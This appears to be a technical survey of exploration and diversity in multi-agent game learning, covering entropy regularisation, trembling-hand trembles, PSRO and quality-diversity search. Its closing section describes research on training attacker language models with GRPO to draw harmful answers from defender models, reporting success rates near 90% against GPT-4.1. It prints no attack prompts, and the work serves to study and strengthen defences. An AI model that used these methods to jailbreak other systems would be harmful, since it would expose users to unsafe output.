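The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the broader idea in 1995 as quantal response equilibrium. Researchers often call $\tau$ the temperature. At high temperatures play is almost uniform, and as the temperature falls to zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

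These are the logit equilibria of the four-action game, from solving the equations numerically with the same temperature for both players:

| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well | Loss to best responder | $C_{0.05}$ | $\bar H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 32.2% | 22.5% | 27.7% | 0.23 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.3% | 29.1% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.006 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

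Unlike the fixed bonus for rock, the entropy bonus keeps both rock and well in play, but it makes the learners exploitable. At a temperature of 1, a best responder wins 0.23 a round against them, nearly as much as the 0.25 it wins against uniform play.

An entropy bonus is also an inefficient way to get rock played. For a given share of rock, the mixture that loses least loses only a third of that share, which is 0.017 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.059 at a temperature of 1. The logit equilibrium loses two to four times as much because the entropy bonus pulls all four probabilities towards equality instead of taking rock's share from well alone.

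### Why the learners stop circling

Without regularisation, learners in cyclic games tend to circle or drift outwards. Leonardos and colleagues prove that play converges to a unique logit equilibrium, however many Nash equilibria the original game has, if every agent keeps exploring and every action starts with positive probability. Their result applies to networks in which each agent plays a two-player game with every neighbour, using the same strategy in all of its games. The agents' payoffs, after suitable weighting, must add up to zero.

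The proof measures the distance from the current strategies $x$ to the logit equilibrium $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$. For two players in an ordinary zero-sum game with the same temperature,

$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p\,\|\,x) = -\tau\,\bigl[D(p\,\|\,x) + D(x\,\|\,p)\bigr],$$

where each $D$ adds up both players' divergences. The payoffs don't appear on the right because their effects on the two players cancel. With $\tau = 0$ the distance would never change. With a positive temperature it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$, so at a temperature of 0.2 it halves at least every 3.5 units of learning time. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps, so a program with large steps has no such guarantee.

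Randomising only some agents may not be enough. In one experiment, Leonardos and colleagues arranged seven learners in a chain, where each tried to match the next agent's choice and differ from the previous agent's. When only the first three explored, their final strategies were the same in all 100 runs, but those of the fourth and sixth varied from run to run. In a version of matching pennies, one exploring player was enough to make both settle, but if that player explored heavily, its opponent could settle on a single action. A designer who randomises one side of a contest may therefore narrow the other side's play.

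Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, extend the analysis to games that move between states. Their learners estimate the value of each action and adjust their policies much more slowly than their estimates. The effect of entropy is easiest to see in the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities. In the four-action game, let $z = \ln[\pi(\text{well})/\pi(\text{rock})]$ and let $q$ be the opponent's mixture. Then

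$$\frac{dz}{dt} = q(\text{rock}) + q(\text{well}) - \tau z.$$

Without the last term, the preference for well over rock can only grow, which is why rock died out even among cycling learners. The last term weakens the preference in proportion to its strength, and the two effects balance when $z$ equals $[q(\text{rock}) + q(\text{well})]/\tau$. At a temperature of 0.2, $z$ is 1.72, so the probability of well is about 5.6 times that of rock. The last term also makes the learner forget an action's past advantage over a time of about $1/\tau$, so an agent at a higher temperature recovers faster when a neglected action improves.

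The guarantee is weaker than in the single-state case. Geng and colleagues prove that a fully mixed equilibrium attracts nearby play exactly when $\tau$ exceeds the fastest rate at which the game amplifies small deviations. This doesn't guarantee that learners starting far away will reach it. In a two-state version of matching pennies with far-sighted players, learning without entropy was chaotic, and starting policies that differed by 0.001 soon led to quite different paths. At a temperature of 0.1, all ten sampled starting policies led to the same equilibrium.

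They also prove that entropy keeps every action above a minimum probability. With $M$ actions, rewards no larger than $R$ in size and a discount factor $\gamma$, the minimum is

$$\frac{e^{-B/\tau}}{1 + (M-1)\,e^{B/\tau}}, \qquad B = \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}.$$

The minimum holds at every equilibrium, and throughout training if the learners start with sufficiently even probabilities. But it can be tiny. For the four-action game, the formula guarantees each action a probability of 0.6% at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, it guarantees less than one part in a billion, although rock's actual share is 5.2%. In a longer game with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee at a temperature of 1 is about one part in $10^{18}$. An action with that probability would never come up in training, so a designer has to measure coverage rather than infer it from the theorem.

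### Lowering the price

Most researchers add entropy in order to find strong strategies, and treat the exploitability that comes with it as a cost to remove. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called magnetic mirror descent, which makes the available ways of removing it easy to compare. At each step, the learner chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

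$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a) \;-\; \tau D(\pi\,\|\,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),$$

where $q_t(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ and $\pi_t$ is the current policy. The last term limits the size of the step. The middle term pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, the "magnet". If the magnet is uniform, the pull has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

With a fixed magnet, a temperature of $\tau$ and a step size $\eta$ of at most $\tau/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in the game, the distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1 + \eta\tau$ at every step, so convergence slows as the temperature falls. In the four-action game, where $L$ is 1, the distance is guaranteed to halve within about 18 steps at a temperature of 0.2, but only within about 6,900 steps at 0.01, using the largest permitted step size in each case. This proof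 covers games with a single decision, and longer games if the learners represent their strategies in a particular way. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves a related result for policy gradients in longer games with hidden information, but guarantees only that some policy during learning comes close to the regularised equilibrium, not that the last one does.

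Annealing, which means gradually lowering the temperature, can reduce the loss. Leonardos and colleagues suggest lowering it slowly enough for the learners to keep up with the moving equilibrium, so that they end near a Nash equilibrium. In the four-action game, going from a temperature of 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the loss from 0.04 to 0.006 and rock's share from 5.2% to 1.1%, and both fall to zero at a temperature of zero.

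The other way keeps the temperature constant and moves the magnet. Suppose the players settle at a temperature of 0.2 with a uniform magnet, adopt the resulting policy as the new magnet, and settle again. Rock's share falls from 5.2% to 1.1% at the second stage and about 0.2% at the third. By the second stage, the loss has fallen to 0.016. Each stage penalises only departures from the previous policy, which rarely played rock. A designer who checks that the temperature is still positive could easily miss this drop in coverage.

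Sokota and colleagues tried both approaches on four small games, including two simplified kinds of poker. With each, the current policy moved towards equilibrium and did as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way of solving such games. An improved version of that standard method did best. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence proof is known for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet moves or the temperature falls, so the evidence for convergence in these cases is experimental.

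DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), was an early large-scale success for training with a moving reference. Stratego is a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. DeepNash changed the rewards to discourage departures from a reference policy, trained until play settled, made the settled policy the new reference, and repeated the process. It learned from self-play without search and reached the level of human experts.

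Later evidence suggests that simpler methods can do as well. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared seven algorithms on five games with hidden information, such as a version of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has millions of information states but is small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. Over 7,000 training runs, ordinary policy gradient methods matched or beat the specialised ones, including the method behind DeepNash. The ordinary methods included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. In the 2022 experiments, PPO with default settings had not reliably become less exploitable with training.

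Rudolph and colleagues used much more entropy than is usual for a single agent, and suggest that earlier researchers may have overlooked such settings. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of entropy from that of the other tuning. They warn that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and that all the algorithms might have improved with more than 10 million steps. The results support using entropy to achieve strong play, but they don't show how much of each game the agents visited. Rudolph and colleagues note that a policy for a large game has to play well in a vast number of situations that never came up in training, so success depends partly on how well the network generalises.

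### Forced mistakes

Game theorists also studied permanent randomness as a way to test equilibria. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed supposing that players' hands tremble, so that they choose every available action with at least a small probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

Trembles make neglected positions affect payoffs. In the two-move game described earlier, the first player stops, so the second player never discovers that its plan to go right is a mistake. If the first player continues by accident 1% of the time, going right lowers the second player's average payoff by 0.02 a game compared with going left. A plan that takes less from the first player than it could, such as the option that takes only 0.2, also becomes inferior, by 0.008 a game. Without trembles, neither difference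 would affect the second player's payoff at a Nash equilibrium.

Selten's trembles give every action a minimum probability that, unlike in logit play, doesn't depend on how much payoff the mistake loses. This makes them less exploitable than logit play in the four-action game. Suppose that both players must choose every action at least 5% of the time and take this into account. At the equilibrium of this restricted game, they play rock exactly 5% of the time and take that probability from well, apart from small adjustments to paper and scissors. This is the mixture found earlier to be least exploitable with that much rock. An unrestricted best responder wins only 0.017 a round against it, less than half of what it wins against a logit equilibrium with about the same share of rock. However, a minimum probability doesn't stop learners from circling, because they still play a cyclic game with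 the rest of their probability. A designer who also wants play to settle could combine the minimum with a small entropy bonus.

Trembles reach a position less often the more mistakes it requires. If each player makes a particular mistake 1% of the time, a position that requires four such mistakes occurs about once in 100 million games. Selten's definition allows probabilities as small as we like, but a learner needs to visit a position often enough to estimate what its moves there are worth.

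### Twenty correct moves in a row

The same arithmetic limits every method that randomises one move at a time. An agent that makes each of 20 required moves with probability 1/2 completes the path only about once in a million attempts, much as random play almost never reached the goal in the decoy games. If each required move were as rare as rock at a temperature of 0.2, the agent would succeed less than once in $10^{25}$ attempts. With two options at each step, raising the temperature can lift the probability of a rare move no higher than 1/2, the level under uniform play. More randomness can also stop the agent from completing paths it has learned. Geng and colleagues similarly say of their own model that adding randomness to individual actions may not produce more varied coherent behaviour, and may disrupt behaviour that needs a coordinated sequence.

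So the entropy bonus can reach its maximum while the agent stays near its starting point. An agent that moves left or right at random along a line is typically only four or five sites from its start after 20 steps.

### Starting from recorded positions

A designer can avoid the long path by starting some training games further along it. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, begin a fraction $\beta$ of games from positions in recorded play and the rest from the normal opening. If $d_0$ is the usual distribution of starting positions and $d_{\mathcal D}$ picks evenly from the recordings, the new distribution is

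$$\tilde d_0 = (1-\beta)\,d_0 + \beta\,d_{\mathcal D}.$$

Starting partway along the path could greatly reduce the exploration needed. An agent that starts one move from the end of the 20-move path finds the right move in two attempts on average. If it then starts two moves from the end, it has only one new move to find. Working backwards takes about 40 attempts and 420 moves in total, assuming that the agent learns each move as soon as it succeeds. Lanier and colleagues cite single-agent research by Salimans and Chen in which starting from positions in a demonstration reduced the amount of exploration from exponential to quadratic in the length of the path. Their own method picks recorded positions at random instead of working backwards.

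They tested it on three-card Kuhn poker and four-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. To make exploration hard, they required an agent to walk across a grid to a particular square before each action. The squares were 10 or 20 steps away, and the time limit allowed no wasted steps. An agent that ran out of time forfeited the game, which was worse than any normal loss. With five possible moves at each step, an agent moving at random reaches a given square at most about once in 39,000 tries when it is 10 steps away, and once in 516 million when it is 20 steps away.

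The recordings came from 1,000 games by a scripted player that walked correctly but chose its card-game actions at random, so they showed the learners which situations could arise in play without showing them good strategy. The learners used PPO, with a pull towards either uniform play or a moving average of their own past parameters.

Without the grid, all the methods reached similarly low exploitability, so exploration wasn't the obstacle there. At a distance of 10 in Goofspiel, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, while learners that used recorded positions did substantially better. At a distance of 20, ordinary self-play stayed at about 6 and learned essentially nothing, although it had the same kinds of regularisation. Learners that used recorded positions kept improving in both games. In Goofspiel, starting every game from a recorded position worked better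 than starting half of them that way, probably because agents that began at the normal opening usually forfeited and learned little.

Changing the starting positions can also change the equilibrium if players have hidden information. Lanier and colleagues constructed a game to show this. The first player secretly chooses A or B, and the second player then chooses A or B without seeing that choice. These are the payoffs to the first player:

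| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | −1 | +1 |
| **First player: B** | +1 | −10 |

At the only equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 11/13, or about 85%, and the second player wins an average of 9/13 per game. But suppose the recordings come from players who chose at random. In games that start after the first player's recorded choice, that choice is B half the time, so the second player averages 4.5 by choosing B and 0 by choosing A. If training always starts from recordings, these games are so common that the second player always prefers B, even if the first player chooses A whenever it gets to choose. Against an opponent who always chooses A, a second player trained this way would lose 1 every game instead of winning an average of 9/13.

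In the experiment, training entirely from recorded positions left exploitability above 0.7 even without the grid. Kuhn poker and Goofspiel showed little sign of the bias, so its size depends on the game. In games such as Go, both players see everything, so a player can't form wrong beliefs about hidden information from the starting position.

The proposed correction adds a marker to what the agents observe, showing whether a game began normally or from a recording. Each agent can then learn a separate strategy for each kind of game, and after training the designer uses only the one for normal games. Lanier and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium of the combined game, the strategies for normal starts are an equilibrium of the original game. This requires some games to start normally, so $\beta$ must be below 1. The proof doesn't guarantee that learners will find the equilibrium.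 Normal games still contain the full 20-step walk, so the method relies on a shared network to carry over what the agents learn from recorded starts. With half of the games starting each way, the method worked in the constructed game at a distance of 20, where ordinary self-play failed to explore and training only from recordings gave the biased result.

The method needs a simulator that can restore a complete position, including hidden information, and recordings that reach the parts of the game the designer cares about. The experiments used scripted recordings that visited every choice in small games, but human players may all overlook the same choices. Starting some of KataGo's games from known traps, for example, still left it vulnerable to new variants of those traps.

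## Do populations of different strategies cover more?

A population of strategies can cover more than a single learner, but the standard method for building a population stops adding strategies once it contains an equilibrium. A bonus for strategies that differ from the existing ones can keep the population growing. The designer then has to decide which differences to reward, and most researchers have chosen differences that help players reach equilibrium.

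### Policy-space response oracles

Marc Lanctot and others introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. It extends an older method, double oracle, to games too large for exact best responses:

1. Keep a set of strategies for each player, called the population.
2. Play the stored strategies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game whose actions are the stored strategies, and solve it for an equilibrium mixture.
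4. Train a new strategy, usually by reinforcement learning, to do as well as possible against that mixture.
5. Add the new strategy to the population and return to step 2.

Step 3 can use other mixtures. Putting all the weight on the latest strategy gives self-play, and weighting all the strategies equally gives a form of fictitious play.

This is PSRO on the four-action game, starting from rock. (Paper and well are equally good responses to rock, and here the algorithm picks paper.)

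| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Best response wins | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Well | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| All four | A third each of paper, scissors, well | None | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the loss of the least exploitable mixture of the stored strategies. With rock, paper and scissors stored, that mixture is 3/9 rock, 4/9 paper and 2/9 scissors. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, prove that under PSRO this loss never rises and eventually reaches zero in any finite game. The exploitability of the equilibrium mixture can rise before then.

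PSRO stops at the fourth row because no response earns more than 0. The population includes rock only because PSRO started from it. If PSRO starts from paper, it adds scissors and then either rock or well, which beat scissors by the same amount. If it picks well, it stops without adding rock. Well scores at least as much as rock against every strategy, so rock can enter the population only at the start or through a tie.

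The final mixture never plays rock, even when the population includes it, so new strategies that train against that mixture never practise against rock. A designer therefore has to check the mixture as well as the list of stored strategies.

The same thing happens in the disc game, where the equilibrium is the centre of the disc. Any three agents that surround the centre can be mixed to imitate it, so PSRO stops once it has found three. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that agents further out would win by more against a predictable opponent, but nothing in PSRO rewards finding them. They also note that giving players a way to force a tie would make the equilibrium trivial to find, even though the game could still contain many strategies worth discovering.

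### Training on strengths or on weaknesses

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy was the rectified response mentioned earlier, in which each strategy in the equilibrium mixture trains a successor only against the strategies it already beats or ties. The aim is to increase what they call effective diversity,

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\max\bigl(\phi(w_i,w_j),\,0\bigr),$$

where $p_i$ is the weight of strategy $w_i$ in the mixture and $\phi$ is the result between two strategies. If one strategy beats all the others, $d$ is zero. With paper, scissors and well at a third each, three pairings produce wins, so $d$ is 3/9. Adding rock leaves it at 3/9 because rock has no weight, so this remedy doesn't help rock either.

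Ignoring weaknesses is meant to keep the population diverse. If rock trains against paper, it becomes more like scissors, and the population becomes more alike. In the disc game, agents move outwards when they train on their strengths and inwards when they train on their weaknesses.

The rectified response can also miss an action that beats every member of the population. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that wins 0.4 against each of the others. Rock trains against rock and scissors, and against those two, rock averages 0.5 while the fourth action averages 0.4. The same is true of paper and scissors with their own training opponents, so the population never adds the fourth action. Ordinary PSRO would add it immediately. In the card-bidding game Goofspiel, Yao and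 colleagues found that rectified populations won only 39% of games against ordinary PSRO.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, used a population of agents to find and fix weaknesses. Its main agents trained against themselves and against past members of a "league", meeting the opponents that beat them most often. Other agents, called main exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the whole league. Both kinds of exploiter regularly restarted from networks trained on human games, which gave them a chance to find a different weakness. Perez Nieves and colleagues cite this work as finding that fixing weaknesses mattered more than amplifying strengths.

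An exploiter doesn't need to be hard to beat, so it can specialise in an odd strategy that would be too risky for a main agent. It resembles the adversary that beat KataGo, except that the main agents keep learning from its attacks. But an exploiter is trained only to win. Against a main agent playing the equilibrium of the four-action game, it would have no reason to choose rock.

### Rewarding different results

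A designer can also pay each new strategy for being unlike the stored ones. Perez Nieves and colleagues measure this with the table of results $M$, where each row shows how one strategy does against every opponent:

$$\text{diversity} = \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(I - (MM^\top + I)^{-1}\bigr).$$

The formula comes from determinantal point processes, which pick random subsets in which similar items rarely appear together. The formula gives the average size of the subset, so a population of near-copies scores low however large it is. For example, a player who chooses rock 99% of the time and one who chooses it 98% of the time count as barely different.

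In the four-action game, a population of paper, scissors and well scores 1.5 when it plays against itself. Adding a second copy of paper raises the score to 1.67, while adding rock instead raises it to 2. So this bonus favours rock if it is weighted heavily enough to make up for rock's losses.

Perez Nieves and colleagues tested the method on 28 tables of results from real games, including one for 888 StarCraft policies. On the StarCraft table, it reached lower exploitability than any other method tested and used fewer than 50 of the policies, while the other methods levelled off at higher levels. These tests used recorded results, so the algorithm combined existing policies and didn't have to train new ones.

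Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, use a more direct measure, which they call response diversity. If $a$ lists the new strategy's results against the stored opponents, the bonus is its squared distance from the nearest mixture of existing rows:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\lVert M^\top\beta - a\rVert^2, \qquad \beta \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \beta_k = 1.$$

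The set of all such mixtures is called the gamescape. Suppose the players have stored paper, scissors and well. Rock scores −1, +1 and −1 against these, which puts it at a squared distance of 0.83 from the gamescape. Rock loses a third of a point on average, so a bonus weight above 0.4 makes it worth adding.

However, the bonus also rewards losing in new ways. Suppose the game had a fifth action that always forfeits. It would lose one point, but its squared distance from the gamescape would be 3. At any bonus weight above 1/3, the player would add this action and prefer it to rock. Yao and colleagues warn about such deliberate losses and suspect they are why Liu and colleagues turn on response diversity only late in the training of each strategy.

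### Rewarding different play

Liu and colleagues combine response diversity with behavioural diversity, which compares how often two strategies visit each state and take each action there. Behavioural diversity is infeasible to calculate exactly in large games, so they approximate it with a bonus similar to the one in random network distillation. The learning network is trained only on data from the current mixture and stays fixed while the new strategy trains, so the bonus doesn't fade as that strategy gains experience.

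Comparing a new strategy only with the current mixture leaves a gap, as Yao and colleagues note, because it could duplicate a stored strategy that has no weight in the mixture. Their own method compares it with every mixture of stored strategies, a set $\mathcal H$ that they call the policy hull:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Bigl[\,u(\pi,\sigma) + \lambda\min_{\pi'\in\mathcal H} D(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\Bigr].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the opponent's equilibrium mixture, $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states that play reaches. In the four-action game, rock has infinite divergence from any mixture of the other three actions, so any positive $\lambda$ would add rock to the population. Neural networks usually give every action some probability, which makes the bonus finite.

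Measures of play have the opposite weakness to measures of results, in that they can count equivalent strategies as different. If the game had two identical wells, always playing one would count as infinitely different from always playing the other, although no opponent could gain or lose by the change. A measure of results would count the two as duplicates. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to exclude such harmless variations in play, and also agents that "lose in new and surprising ways", which response diversity doesn't exclude.

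### Does more diversity make players harder to beat?

Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability. The four-action game illustrates both points. The forfeiting action enlarges the gamescape but can't make any mixture harder to beat. Now suppose one player has stored rock, paper and scissors while its opponent has stored only paper and scissors. Well gets the same results as rock against both, so adding it doesn't enlarge the gamescape, yet it lowers the loss of the player's least exploitable mixture from 0.11 to zero.

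Enlarging the policy hull can't raise population exploitability, because the player can still use all its old mixtures. Yao and colleagues also prove that if their method can no longer enlarge the hull, the population contains an equilibrium. In Goofspiel with eight cards, their final strategies won an average of 62% of games against three other versions of PSRO. Their method also ended with lower exploitability in Leduc poker and on the StarCraft table.

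Liu and colleagues' results are less clear. One of their test games has several hills on a plane, and a good player has to use all of them. A version of PSRO that trains several responses at once, with no diversity bonus, reached an exploitability of 0.132. Adding both diversity bonuses produced the most varied paths across the hills but barely changed exploitability (0.133). Adding only the behavioural diversity bonus raised it to 0.411.

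Liu and colleagues reply that exploitability measures only one mixture and can undervalue the population behind it. For example, a player who has stored rock, paper and scissors can mix them perfectly, but if its opponent has stored only rock, under PSRO it will play paper every time, which loses to scissors. They therefore measure what the population could guarantee with its best mixture. On that measure, using both bonuses did better than using neither at each of the five opponent strengths, but only by 0.003 to 0.005. In simulated football, where neither measure is practical, the combined method had the largest goal difference against built-in opponents and won about 60% of games against the other methods.

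All these tests measure whether variety leads to stronger play. A designer who wants a wide range of strategies for another purpose, such as giving human players varied opponents, could reasonably prefer a method that produces more variety even if it does no better on exploitability.

### Recent work prefers small populations

Each new strategy in PSRO requires a full training run, and the payoff table grows with the square of the population. In a symmetric game, 50 strategies form 1,225 pairs and 888 form about 394,000, and each pair may have to play many games. Balduzzi and colleagues left this computation out of their comparisons because their populations were small. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) also notes that PSRO has to store more strategies as training continues, unlike a neural version of fictitious play.

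Recent work therefore tries to avoid adding unnecessary strategies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that, like the standard approach, pick the training mixture using only results between stored strategies. It shows that for every such rule there is a game in which PSRO either never finds an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. With 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses three, PSRO could need 99 additions, while a rule with access to results between all 100 strategies would need at most five.

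Zhang and colleagues' own method trains responses to several mixtures. It estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each response, then keeps the one that lowers exploitability most. It also adds a best response to the improved population. Shared networks reduce the computation needed to train the extra candidates. Zhang and colleagues report lower exploitability with far fewer additions than earlier versions of PSRO.

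The method uses variety to generate candidate strategies, then discards most of them. In the four-action game, adding rock can't make the population any less exploitable once it contains paper, scissors and well. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) also aims for faster convergence. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) tries to avoid playing the games that fill the payoff table, and points out that behavioural diversity doesn't need them. It also repeats the warning that a population with a larger gamescape may be no closer to equilibrium.

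### Keeping the best of every kind

Quality-diversity search makes coverage an explicit goal. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviour into cells and stores the best solution found so far in each one. It repeatedly changes a stored solution at random and tests the result. It keeps the new solution if that solution's cell is empty or if the new solution scores higher than the one already there. If each action of the four-action game had its own cell, the algorithm would keep rock once it found it, because it would compare rock only with other ways of playing rock. Researchers also use such collections to find attacks on language models.

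In a contest, both the score and the behaviour of a strategy depend on the opponent, so a search against fixed opponents covers only part of the game. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) improves GAME, a method that takes turns searching for strategies on each side. In the experiments, each generation faced 50 fixed opponents and kept up to 20 different strategies against each. From these strategies, up to 1,000 in total, the algorithm chose 50 as opponents for the other side's next generation.

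They compared several ways of making that choice. The original method uses a neural network to compare pictures of the play and picks strategies whose matches look different. The new method, Ranking, plays all 1,000 strategies against the previous 50 opponents and orders those opponents from easiest to hardest for each strategy. It then groups strategies with similar rankings and picks the one with the best average score in each group. The reasoning is that two strategies pose different challenges if different opponents struggle against them.

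Anne and colleagues tested the methods on Pong, a chase between a cat and a mouse, and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders. They ran each method 20 times per game and then played the final strategies from every run against each other. Their coverage measure grouped these strategies by ranking and counted the share of groups that a set of 50 reached. They also measured expertise:

$$\min_{\text{opponents } y}\;\max_{\text{strategies } x}\; f(x,y),$$

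where $f$ is a score from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 is a win. Expertise is high if the set contains a good answer to every opponent. In the four-action game, paper, scissors and well already include a winning answer to every action, so adding rock wouldn't improve it.

These are median results for the two chases, with a random choice of opponents for comparison:

| Side | Coverage, Ranking | Coverage, random | Expertise, Ranking | Expertise, random |
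|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 55% | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Mouse | 62% | 53% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Pursuers | 52% | 55% | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Evaders | 55% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

With opponents chosen at random, there was at least one mouse that no cat in the typical set of 50 could beat. With Ranking, the typical set had a winning cat for every mouse in the tournament. In Pong, Ranking had a higher win rate but no advantage in expertise, because every method could find a player that tied and none could find one that did better.

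Coverage was a poor guide to expertise. For example, randomly chosen opponents gave the pursuers slightly better coverage but worse expertise. The original method, which chose by appearance, did about as well overall as random choice. This supports the objection that distance between strategies may be cosmetic, since two matches can look different without testing different abilities.

Even the better sets were less varied than their size suggests. For each set of 50 strategies, Anne and colleagues looked for the smallest group of opponents that could beat every strategy at least once. The median group size was never more than three. They conclude that these games may not contain many distinct ways to win, or that the small networks they used couldn't represent them.

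Ranking needs many matches to collect the information it uses. In each generation, the tournament took 50,000 matches on top of 100,000 for the search, though the other methods received the same total number of matches. Comparing the final strategies took about 16 million matches per game, more than ten times as many as a single run. Anne and colleagues think a smaller tournament would probably be enough to choose the opponents.

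Language models can propose new strategies, because a strategy can be a short program. Anne and colleagues describe two systems of this kind. In Digital Red Queen (Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes programs that compete to survive inside a simulated computer. Each new program faces all the previous winners, and MAP-Elites preserves variety within each round. The system still selects each winner by how well it does against many opponents, so it favors robust programs rather than searching for every way to beat a given one.

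Dharna, Lu and Clune (2024) used a language model to write Python programs for both sides of a pursuit game. Their system kept an archive of programs and measured how new each one was by converting its code into a list of numbers and comparing that list with those of the other programs. This takes little compute because it requires no matches, but two programs with very different code can play identically, and changing a single number in a program can produce a new strategy.

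## What happens when language models attack and defend in training?

When one language model learns to attack another, its attacks often become more successful and more alike. This can happen even if the defending model never changes, so it doesn't require an equilibrium. The more likely cause is that training rewards the attacker only for success.

### Red teaming as a game

Red teaming means searching a system for faults before someone exploits them. In the automated version, an attacker model writes a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, a defender model responds, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the response. A defender that trains on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to resist only those, so researchers also train the attacker to find new ones.

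In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an attacker model and a defender model in alternation. The judge gives each response a harm score $A$ between 0 and 1. The attacker earns $A$ and the defender earns $1 - A$, so these rewards are directly opposed. The defender could maximise this reward by refusing every request, so it also earns a reward for helpful answers to harmless requests. The attacker earns a further reward for prompts that are coherent and on topic.

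None of these rewards depends on variety, so an attacker that finds one reliable weakness can keep using it, as the first adversary against KataGo did.

The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes several attacks for the same harmful request, and the method compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

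$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

The attacker becomes more likely to write attacks with a positive advantage $A_i$ and less likely to write those with a negative one. Suppose that a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and four of 16 attacks succeed. Each failure then has an advantage of −0.58, and each success has an advantage of 1.73, whether it is a new kind of attack or a copy of an old one.

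If all 16 attacks for a request fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new attacks. They therefore trained the attacker alone before training the defender as well.

### Varied wording and varied strategy

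After training with this method, a 14-billion-parameter attacker that could send several messages succeeded on 90–91% of requests against GPT-4.1, up from about 60%. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attacks converged on a narrow set of approaches.

The researchers tested whether entropy regularisation, which keeps every action in use in the four-action game, would prevent this. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed defender. One had no entropy control, one received an entropy bonus, and the third used OPEFO, a method that rebalances the updates to keep entropy steady. The bonus applied to the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each attack, where they expected the model to settle on a strategy.

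| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Difference in meaning between attacks | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus raised token entropy by more than half but made the attacks only slightly more different in meaning, and it lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples, they found more variety in phrasing and surface details but still a narrow set of strategies. Raising the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the text incoherent.

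A standard identity for entropy helps to explain this. If every text belongs to exactly one strategy, then

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{strategy}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{strategy}).$$

The last term is the variety of wording within each strategy. An attacker with one strategy and 1,000 equally likely wordings has a text entropy of $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. An attacker with ten equally likely strategies and one wording for each has only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. A designer who wants to find many weaknesses would prefer the second attacker, but an entropy bonus on text rewards the first three times as much. An attacker is also less likely to reduce its success by rewording an attack that works than by trying a different strategy.

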